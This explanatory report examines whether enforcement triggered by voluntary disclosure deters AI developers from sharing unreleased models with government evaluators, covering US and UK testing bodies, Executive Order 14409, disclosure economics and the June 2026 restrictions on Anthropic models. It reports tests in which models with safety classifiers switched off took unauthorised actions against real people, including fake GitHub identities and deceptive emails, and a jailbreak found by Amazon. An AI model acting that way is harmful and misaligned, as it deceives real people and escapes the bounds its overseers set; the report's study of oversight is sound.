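# Whether enforcement triggered by disclosure discourages AI developers from sharing models with government evaluators

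## How governments get to test unreleased AI models

Pre-deployment sharing means giving an outside evaluator access to an AI model before its public release. The United States and the United Kingdom each have a government body that tests models before release, and several of the largest AI developers take part, mostly by choice. A developer can decline, share a model late, or share less than the evaluators would like.

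A government that tests a model may also have the power to restrict it. Disclosure-triggered enforcement is a restriction, investigation or penalty that begins with information the developer itself supplied. A chilling effect occurs when people do less of something lawful and useful because they fear what may follow. The prediction here is that developers will show officials less if showing them a model can lead to restrictions on it. This became a practical concern in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models and President Trump invited developers to submit models voluntarily.

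### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The models discussed here are mainly large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text and code. They can write software, answer technical questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same skills can be used for harm. For example, a model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in a hospital's network can also help an extortionist find those flaws.

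Developers therefore add safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for a working cyberattack, and they add classifiers, which are separate programs that scan questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. A user might present the request as fiction or break it into pieces that each look harmless.

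Safeguards limit what a model will do for a user but mostly leave its underlying abilities in place. Evaluators therefore have to measure both how dangerous the model would be without safeguards and how much effort it takes to get past them. If a model would be dangerous without safeguards but its safeguards are hard to get past, people can reasonably disagree about whether it is safe to release.

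### Why a developer would agree to a test

Intelligence agencies hold classified information on how hostile states break into networks, and weapons laboratories know which steps in making a chemical or biological weapon are hard. A developer whose staff lack security clearances cannot write a good test for these dangers. OpenAI has described working with the US testing body for more than a year on cyber, chemical-biological and other national security risks. In July 2025 the two also probed ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, for security holes that OpenAI could then fix. The company therefore got skilled security work as well as an assessment of its product.

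Another motive is credibility, because cautious buyers give little weight to a developer's own assurance that its model is safe. *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (PYMNTS, 2026) suggested that banks and other regulated companies could come to treat a government test as a seal of inspection. This forecast is not yet evidence of what buyers do. The motive may also be partly political. When OpenAI agreed to testing in 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that it was important "that this happens at a national level" (quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, Nextgov/FCW, 2024). A company that would rather deal with one federal tester than with many state regulators has a reason to make federal testing work.

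Governments can also require testing of the models they buy. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, May 2026) reported a plan to have the Pentagon safety-test any model that federal, state or local governments use. Under such a rule, a developer that refused testing would lose those buyers. Companies with large public contracts would have the strongest motive to agree, while a laboratory that sells mainly to consumers or gives its models away would have little.

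### The testing bodies and their agreements

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each gave the institute access to the company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

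Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST would not release them, and a spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities" to Nextgov/FCW. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the memoranda limit how the government may use its findings, the term that matters most for the argument that enforcement discourages developers from sharing models.

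In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CAISI continued the testing. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that covered pre-deployment evaluations and other research. By then CAISI had reported more than 40 evaluations. Including Anthropic and OpenAI, the announcements had now named five developers.

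By November 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's page of that title, though its reports from the summer still carry the name CAISI. Its stated duties include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. None of its stated duties gives it power to block or recall a model, but they do include joint work with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The centre's parent department also administers export controls, the rules on which technologies may go to foreign countries and foreign nationals. Developers therefore have to consider who else will read the test results, even if they trust the testers.

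The United Kingdom created its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. It also tests frontier models, including American ones. An American developer can share models with both bodies, but only the US government can easily shut down its business.

### What access consists of

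Evaluators can get different levels of access to a model. With the most limited access, they send questions to a finished model much as a customer would, but before its release. Deeper access can include a longer testing period, unfinished versions of the model, the company's own test results, or a version with some safeguards reduced or switched off. Evaluators want reduced safeguards because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and someone who later jailbreaks or steals the model could bypass the refusal and use that ability.

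Tests in July 2026 showed how much such access can reveal. UK AISI connected Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to the internet and turned off key cyber-safety classifiers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They set up fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to maintainers of real software. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours but could not fully explain why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets. Tests on the ordinary commercial versions might have missed these actions. Such evidence is valuable for safety, but a nervous official might also act on it.

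A developer wary of enforcement could keep its agreement with CAISI but supply the model only a week before launch, leave every safeguard on, or answer fewer questions about its internal tests. Counts of agreements, or even of evaluations, would not show this chilling effect.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set out a second way for developers to share models with the government, alongside the CAISI agreements. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to build the scheme: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

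The scheme starts with a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tasks for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Section 3(a) requires both this process and a threshold, and a model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so it is unclear how much a company will learn about where the threshold is. The definition doesn't include biological and chemical risks, which CAISI also tests for.

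Section 3(b) describes three voluntary steps for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before attackers have the same tool.

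The 30 days in the order run before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", although press accounts usually describe them as a period before public release. Public release follows the release to partners, so it could come well over a month after officials first see the model. Thirty days is also a maximum, considerably less than the minimum of 90 days before public release that the White House had considered in an earlier draft, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 20 May.

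Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security published an argument that the president could not have imposed one without a statute anyway. Others doubted how much difference the disclaimer made. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, pointed out that a government benchmark is exactly what a mandatory regime would need. By 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation had published *What Should Be Done* (2026), which argued that the order amounted to compulsory pre-approval in practice and cited that month's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, reached much the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto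 Licensing System* (2026).

Both camps can be right, because the disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises. Under section 5, agencies keep every power they already hold under other laws, including export controls, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer could therefore submit a model voluntarily and still face a compulsory restriction under an older statute, without any breach of the order. The closest thing to protection is in section 3(b), which makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure. A requirement on use could bar officials from passing test results to enforcement staff, but the order leaves that decision to the framework that the agencies were to write.

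### The unpublished framework of August 2026

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present, but was unsure whether the text they saw was final. Companies that were not invited still lacked information about the framework (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

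The public knows about the framework's contents from people who attended or heard about the briefings. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gave the fullest account. The framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source (the developer keeps its inner workings private) and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios's sources found no clear definition of those capabilities or risks. Officials from several offices would share the review. The models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release instead of early ones.

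One reported term could itself discourage developers from sharing models. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that submits a model would lose some internal use of it for up to a month, and developers rely on their newest models for their own research. The phrase could equally refer to government employees, in which case the limit would protect the developer's secrets. Without the text, it is unclear which employees are meant.

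In early August, the framework left out open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. By 13 August, the White House was preparing to include them, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026).

Efforts to make the document public have so far failed. CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy filed a records request and sued, and the government handed over 132 pages with almost everything blacked out (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026). The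 second question is relevant to UK AISI.

If the agencies wrote good rules on use and nondisclosure, those rules would be the best available answer to a developer's fears. Companies that have seen the rules may find them reassuring. Because the rules are secret, other developers can judge only by the order, which promises very little, and by what happened in June.

### The chilling-effect argument in steps

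Stated in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers share unreleased models mostly by choice, and they control how early, how fully and in what form they share.
2. Testing can give officials information about a model's dangers that they would otherwise have lacked, or would have got later.
3. Officials can use that information to restrict the model, under powers that exist whatever the testing agreement provides.
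4. Developers therefore expect that sharing raises their chance of a costly restriction.
5. When that expected cost outweighs what sharing brings them (expertise, credibility, contracts), they share less.
6. They hold back most where a test would look worst, so the government loses sight of the models it most needs to see, and enforcement meant to improve safety ends up reducing it.

The first three steps describe the American arrangements fairly well, as far as outsiders can see. The later steps are doubtful. Step 4 fails if officials would have restricted the model anyway, since the developer then loses nothing by having shared it. Step 5 depends on how the risk compares with the benefits of sharing, and a company with large government contracts may accept considerable risk before it shares less. Step 6 has the most demanding conditions, because a developer must know or suspect that its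 model will test badly, and officials must not treat its silence as a warning sign.

In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service listed among the drawbacks of taking part that a company may face "more probing questions" about its model's design, training data and internal test results. It also suggested that Congress consider how the suspension of an Anthropic model might affect industry compliance with the order, but it did not estimate the size of that effect.

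### Three ways that enforcement can begin

Whether step 4 holds depends on where officials got their information. People who publicly debate enforcement and sharing often conflate three possible sources, which give developers quite different incentives.

Enforcement may begin with the developer's own disclosure. For example, a company submits a model, evaluators find that it can break into well-defended networks, and officials restrict it because of that finding. The company could have avoided the restriction, at least for a while, by withholding the model, because officials would have had nothing to act on. The chilling-effect argument is about cases like this.

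Enforcement may instead begin when a third party, such as a customer, a rival or an independent researcher, discovers a jailbreak and reports it to the government. The developer cannot prevent this by withholding its model from CAISI. It may even have reason to share the model, since government testers who found the jailbreak first would give it time to fix the problem quietly. The developer can, however, limit reports from trusted partners, who have the model early only because the developer allowed it. After such a report, a company might keep sharing with the government but reduce the number of partners.

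Enforcement may instead begin with a model's public release. Once a model is on the market, officials can examine it without its maker's cooperation. According to NIST, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released it as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. A restriction triggered by release applies equally to developers whether or not they shared the model beforehand. It gives a company reasons to delay a launch or keep a strong model for internal use, but no reason to avoid a test. It may even encourage testing, since a problem is usually cheaper to fix before launch than after.

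Real cases can mix these. Officials might learn of a danger from a voluntary test but wait until launch day to act, or they might receive an outsider's report about a model they had already tested and passed. The timing of a restriction and the existence of a testing agreement are therefore poor guides to why officials acted. A better guide is whether they would have done the same thing at the same time if the developer had shown them nothing.

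## What economic theory predicts about sharing under threat of enforcement

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied choices much like a developer's decision to share or withhold an unreleased AI model. Most of their work is about sellers who know the faults of their goods, or about people who can report their own violations or hope nobody notices. Much of the reasoning applies to voluntary AI testing.

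### A simple model of the choice

A short calculation shows what the choice depends on. It is an illustration with hypothetical figures, not an estimate for any real company.

Let b be the developer's net benefit from sharing an AI model before release, leaving enforcement aside. It includes the value of expert testing and credibility with buyers, minus staff time and the risk of leaks. With probability q, the testers find something that leads officials to restrict the model, and the developer loses L. Sharing is then worth b − qL on average.

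A developer that does not share has the same problem with the same probability q. The government learns of it by another route with probability r, perhaps because a customer reports it or because officials test the model after release. A restriction at that point costs M, so withholding is worth −qrM on average. The developer does at least as well by sharing when

b ≥ q(L − rM).

The term in brackets is the extra cost a developer with a problem can expect from sharing. Suppose b is $30 million, q is 0.2 and L is $500 million.

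| M | r | q(L − rM) | Better choice when b = $30m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500m | 0.2 | $80m | Withhold |
| $500m | 0.8 | $20m | Share |
| $625m | 0.8 | $0 | Share |

The restriction costs the same in the first two rows. The developer's choice changes because officials are more likely to find the problem without its help, and it switches from withholding to sharing at r = 0.7. In the third row, a developer that withheld the model pays more if the problem comes out, by just enough to offset its chance of escaping notice, so enforcement no longer discourages sharing. The strength of the chilling effect therefore depends on how much more the developer expects to lose from enforcement if it shares than if it withholds. While there is a difference, more severe enforcement increases it. If L and M both double to $1 billion at r = 0.8, the right-hand side rises to $40 million and the developer withholds.

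M could be larger than L because customers depend on the model after release, which makes withdrawing it expensive, and because officials may be angrier about a problem the developer kept from them. It could also be smaller, because the developer has already had some months of sales, and officials may see less point in severely restricting one model if rivals have released equally capable ones in the meantime.

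The value of r also varies by model and by danger. It is high for easily found dangers in a model on the market, because anyone can probe the model. It is low for a model that a company keeps for its own use, and for dangers that take long access or the developer's help to uncover. The theory therefore predicts that enforcement discourages sharing most when r is low, which is also when government testers have the most to add.

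Developers usually have a rough idea of q, the chance of a damaging finding, from their own tests. With the figures in the first row, a developer shares its model only if it estimates q at 7.5% or less. With those in the second row, it shares if its estimate is 30% or less. Developers therefore withhold models with alarming test results and share the rest.

Mistaken findings make the problem worse. Suppose that half of the 20% chance of a restriction comes from false alarms, which officials would not have raised without testing the model. Even if officials would have found 80% of the real problems without the developer sharing the model, the right-hand side is $60 million, with $10 million from real problems and $50 million from false alarms. The developer therefore withholds the model, even though officials would have found most of the real problems without it.

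### Smaller penalties for those who report

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) derives nearly the same condition for people who have done something harmful. In its model, an authority examines people at random and fines those it catches. Someone who reports the act first pays a smaller fine and avoids the examination. People report only if the smaller fine is no more than the full fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If b is zero in the calculation above, the condition becomes L ≤ rM, which is the same rule.

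Their main result is that such a scheme saves money without weakening deterrence. The authority no longer has to examine people who confess. If it sets the smaller fine at exactly the expected value of the larger one, the harmful act costs people as much as before, so they commit it no more often. People who dislike risk also gain, because they exchange an uncertain large penalty for a certain small one.

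The discount has to be larger when detection is less likely. If the fine for being caught later is $500 million, the fine for reporting can be at most $400 million when the chance of detection is 80%, and at most $100 million when it is 20%. Kaplow and Shavell applied this to police work, where the reduction for confessing should be smaller the more evidence the police already have. An AI developer needs a smaller discount than this rule implies, because sharing has benefits of its own. In the first row of the table, cutting L from $500 million to $250 million lowers the right-hand side to $30 million, and the developer is willing to share.

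Officials can more easily reduce a fine than a restriction for developers who disclose. A fine mainly deters, and a small fine that is certain can deter as well as a larger one that is not. A restriction on a dangerous model is meant to prevent harm, and a weaker one may leave the danger in place. Officials have more freedom to reduce whatever they add to the restriction, such as penalties or publicity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) summarises a workshop whose participants suggested safe harbours, which are rules that shield people who report in good faith from specified consequences.

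A developer that submits a model is also not usually confessing to anything, since it may have broken no law and may not know what the testers will find. This difference matters most when testers make mistakes. Kaplow and Shavell found that errors in examinations make self-reporting more valuable, because the authority has to examine more people to maintain deterrence and so saves more when the guilty come forward. In their model, innocent people face the same risk of a mistaken finding with or without a reporting scheme, but the developer of a safe AI model increases that risk by sharing it with testers.

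Kaplow and Shavell gave several reasons why people stay silent under real schemes that reduce penalties for self-reporting. They thought the reductions were often too small, which can be compared with the record of schemes in aviation and environmental regulation. People may also underestimate the penalty or their chance of getting caught. Some do not know that they have done anything reportable, and others know that detection is unlikely in their own case.

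### Silence as bad news

The calculation treats r and M as fixed, but officials can also draw conclusions from a developer's silence. In economic theory, those conclusions can be enough to make every developer disclose.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to explain why sellers disclose what they know. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but cannot lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

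When sellers can disclose the quality of their products, the seller with the best product discloses first to stand apart from the rest. The second best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst is silent. Economists call this process unravelling. If AI developers behaved this way, fear of enforcement would not keep officials uninformed for long. The developer of the safest model would share it, officials would think worse of the models they had not seen, and the developer of the next safest would then share too.

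Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in what he called a persuasion game. One of his examples is a regulated firm facing a regulator. The regulator responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the firm withholds is very unfavourable, so the firm does best to disclose everything. The result holds only if communication is costless and the regulator can detect any withholding.

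He also examined a buyer who can review only some of the evidence. The seller then reports its most favourable results, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. AI evaluators with a few weeks and a small staff are in a similar position. They can allow for this selective reporting, but they still do not see the developer's worst results.

Silence also hurts a developer facing a regulator less than it hurts a seller in a market. A buyer who distrusts an unlabelled box offers less for it. An official's distrust of an unshared model affects the developer only if the official acts on it, such as by examining the model more closely after release or treating a late discovery more harshly. In the calculation, suspicion makes a developer more willing to share only if it raises r or M. Under Executive Order 14409, which keeps sharing voluntary, whether suspicion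 raises either one depends on how officials use their older powers.

### When outsiders cannot tell what a firm knows

In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. In the theory relevant here, outsiders may be unsure whether the manager has any information. They cannot assume the worst about a silent manager, who might be hiding bad news or might have no news.

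Suppose, for example, that AI models have danger scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and officials know that half of all developers have not run the test. If everyone reasons correctly, a developer that knows its score will reveal it only if it is below about 59. The silent group then includes untested models, which average 50, and models with bad results, which average 79. Officials estimate the group's average score at about 59, so a developer with a score of 70 looks safer by saying nothing. If only a tenth of developers are untested, the cut-off rises to about 76. It reaches 100 only if officials are certain that everyone has run the test.

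*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) describes firms with bad results as riding "on the coattails" of those that know nothing. *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure* (Gao and Lu, 2024) finds an exception among investors who take a position in a company's stock before they publish what they know. These investors always disclose their initial evidence, even though, as in Dye's model, the market cannot tell whether they had any.

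Officials can be fairly sure that the largest AI developers have done some testing. They are much less likely to know whether a company ran a particular test, such as one to see whether a model with its safeguards off can help a novice grow a pathogen, or whether a certain jailbreak works. They may not even know that an unreleased model exists. They can therefore infer little from a developer's silence about such matters.

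*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews other reasons why unravelling fails. If disclosure is costly, only sellers with good enough products disclose. Buyers may not notice that information is missing, or may make naive guesses about what silence means. Disclosure can also make a whole industry look bad, which the paper uses to explain why every cigarette maker is reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some cigarettes are less harmful than others. An AI developer could have a similar worry about a finding that would also apply to its rivals' models.

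### Testing less in order to have less to disclose

A firm that fears having to disclose bad test results can choose not to test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will, paradoxically, fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and got a bad result, so the seller may as well test and publish. But if the law requires sellers to disclose any results they have, a law-abiding seller is silent only if it has not tested. Buyers can then believe that it doesn't know its product's quality, which gives it a reason not to test.

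Polinsky and Shavell extended this to firms that have to pay for information about the risks of their products. Under voluntary disclosure, firms publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Information is worth more to a firm under this rule than under mandatory disclosure, because the firm can hide a bad result and because buyers are suspicious of all silent firms, including those with no result. Fewer firms therefore test under mandatory disclosure, but buyers see everything those firms learn.

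Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which. Their model suggests that firms generally test too little under mandatory disclosure. With a straight-line demand curve, for example, the information from testing is worth only half as much to the firm as to society.

Disclosure-triggered enforcement can work in the same way, because it makes bad results more costly. Suppose an internal test costs $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw, and repairing that flaw early would save the developer $200 million. The test is worth $40 million on average, so the developer runs it. If officials learn of every flaw and respond with restrictions that cost the developer $180 million, the test is worth only $4 million, so the developer skips it. Neither the developer nor the government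 then learns of the flaw, and nobody repairs it. This is worse than a refusal to share, because a developer that runs the test but withholds the result can still repair the flaw.

Governments can respond by requiring particular tests, but only those they know to ask for. Polinsky and Shavell gave the example of American bicycle makers, who had to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for anyone heavier. Mattress makers had to test for fire resistance over 30 minutes but not for toxic smoke. Officials who write tests for a new AI model know even less about where its dangers are.

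Polinsky and Shavell also found an exception under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers then expect full compensation and do not need to know the risk, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. The firm still wants to test, because it needs to know its likely costs to set prices. The same reasoning suggests that penalties for harm discourage testing less than penalties for what a developer knew or reported.

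Developers also test for commercial reasons that enforcement does not remove. They need to know how well a model writes and repairs software, and those tests reveal much of its ability to attack software too. A test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon has less commercial use. If developers cut back on internal testing, the theory suggests they would cut biological tests more than cyber tests.

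### How cooperation can shrink without a refusal

Partial sharing can be cheaper for a developer than either full sharing or none. Suppose a shallower government test finds only a quarter of the problems and its benefit to the developer falls from $30 million to $25 million. With the other figures from the first row of the table, the developer's average net cost is $70 million for full sharing, $20 million for withholding and $15 million for the shallow test. A developer that fears enforcement but values its relationship with the testers is therefore likely to keep the agreement and share less under it.

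It could do this in at least five ways.

- It can give access later. Testers then have less time to find problems, and officials are under more pressure to leave an announced launch alone.
- It can supply a weaker version of the model, such as an early one, or one with all its safeguards on.
- It can do less internal testing, which leaves evaluators without results to build on.
- It can put fewer findings in writing. Staff can discuss a problem by phone, which leaves no report to hand over or for an investigator to demand.
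- It can choose a friendlier evaluator, such as a private firm that depends on its fees or a foreign government body with no power over its sales.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) noted that developers may be reluctant to reveal stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards. The paper also gave a more defensible reason for withholding such details: describing a company's safeguards can expose their weaknesses to attackers.

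Other theory concerns the choice of evaluator. Dranove and Jin described car emissions inspectors who may pass failing cars because a reputation for easy passes attracts customers. Competition between evaluators can make this worse, since sellers can shop around and publish only the results they like. According to *Test Design*, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. Officials would learn little from a bare pass about how close a model came to failing or what it did during the test.

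A tough test is risky even without enforcement. *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2011) models firms that can have a new product tested publicly before launch. Passing a tough test greatly improves buyers' opinion of the product and failing one greatly worsens it, but a firm that can change its price gains more from a pass and loses less from a failure. A developer whose model fails a government test cannot escape a restriction by lowering its price, so enforcement removes some of the protection that might have made a tough test attractive.

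Each of these changes also has an innocent explanation. A company may share late because training finished late, or give testers the ordinary version because customers will use that version. This makes a chilling effect hard to detect and even harder to prove.

### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Most of these papers describe a single sale or decision to report, but AI developers deal with the same officials several times a year. To make the strongest possible case for nondisclosure, Grossman assumed that the seller had no lasting relationship with its buyers. Such a relationship should usually encourage sharing. If refusing would cost the developer $60 million in goodwill over later models, sharing is in effect worth $90 million, and the developer shares even in the first row of the table.

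A lasting relationship with evaluators can also discourage sharing. Dranove and Jin noted that a seller with a good product may stay silent for fear of being obliged to disclose later, when its product may measure worse. AI developers have particular reason to fear this because each generation of models tends to be more capable and may therefore look more dangerous. A company that would otherwise share its current model may withhold it so that officials don't come to expect the next one.

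Repeated testing changes the government's incentives as well. If officials restrict a model because of a voluntary test, they prevent one danger but may lose access to later models. Officials who care about future tests would weigh that loss. In the United States, however, the office that imposes restrictions may not be the one that runs the tests and stands to lose access.

Penalties for hiding bad news can also discourage firms from volunteering good news. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds this effect for firms whose value changes over time and which risk lawsuits if they fail to disclose bad news. When hiding a problem is dangerous, outsiders take silence as a sign that there is no problem, so a firm gains less by announcing good news. A government that raises M may therefore hear about more problems but receive fewer voluntary reports that all is well. The paper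 still finds that stricter law may be an efficient way to get firms to disclose information.

There are only a handful of frontier developers, so officials can notice one that doesn't take part more easily than they could notice one silent seller among thousands. But a company loses more from a restriction when its customers can move to a close rival the same day, which raises L.

Rivals can also learn from what a developer discloses. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that can publish a verified warning about a dangerous capability. The warning helps defenders, but it can also reveal how far the laboratory's research has advanced, which may lead a competitor to invest sooner. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often. A subsidy for reporting produces more warnings but makes each one more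 likely to speed up the rival. In the model, a confidential channel alongside public warnings can sharply reduce the rival's response. Private government testing could be such a channel, but a public restriction based on the test would reveal some of what the developer had tried to keep private.

Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on what counts as good news. Every buyer prefers more apples, but a model that is excellent at finding flaws in software attracts customers and alarms officials for the same reason. A developer may therefore advertise an ability while withholding the detailed results that show how strong it is. Officials can also use the advertising to decide which models to examine, so a capable model is harder to keep unnoticed.

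Finally, the calculation assumes that the developer knows q, r, L and M. Real developers have to guess them from very few cases, and a public restriction on one company gives all the others new evidence. They may expect harsher treatment of the models they share, which would make them less willing to share, or they may conclude that officials will find problems without their help, which would make them more willing. Their reaction depends partly on how they think officials learned of the problem.

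## The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models that had launched three days earlier, and by that night Anthropic had switched both off worldwide. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the controls as the first explicit federal limit on the release of a frontier model. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted the launch of its newest model at the government's request. Both companies had dealt openly with officials before launch, so other developers had reason to ask whether that openness had led to the restrictions.

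### Anthropic's warnings and the launch of Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that the model was too good at finding security flaws in software to distribute more widely (Fortune, 2026). Mythos could find flaws in programs that human experts had examined for decades, and could link several flaws into a complete attack without help. Under Project Glasswing, 12 American technology and financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, used it to fix flaws in their own software before attackers could find them. About 40 more software companies joined after Anthropic consulted US security agencies.

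Anthropic also told officials who else would get the model. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on reporting by The Washington Post, wrote that the administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the episode damaged trust, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic's next launch.

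That launch came on 9 June, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of a single model that differed only in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards passed most requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell widely, had its cyber safeguards lifted and went only to Glasswing partners.

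Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards before the launch. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, which would let someone use the model as if it had no safeguards.

Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were imperfect. In its launch post, it disclosed that UK AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, and said that probably nobody could completely rule out such jailbreaks. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a major model, Anthropic (2026) described breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

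Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had also told the government several times when it planned to release Fable 5, and the government did not object. When officials let the launch go ahead, then, they knew the date, had had a chance to test the safeguards, and could read that a British government team was partway to defeating them.

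### Amazon's report and the order of 12 June

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and sells access to its models. Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a prompting method that they documented as a jailbreak. Amazon notified Anthropic promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call he had scheduled about something else.

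The officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Two sources familiar with Amazon said he also stressed his concern about the cyber capabilities of every laboratory's frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon has not confirmed what Jassy said. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

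Sources disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. telling it to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The source familiar with Anthropic who spoke to Herrera and Nolan said the company had received no earlier sign that officials saw Fable as such a threat.

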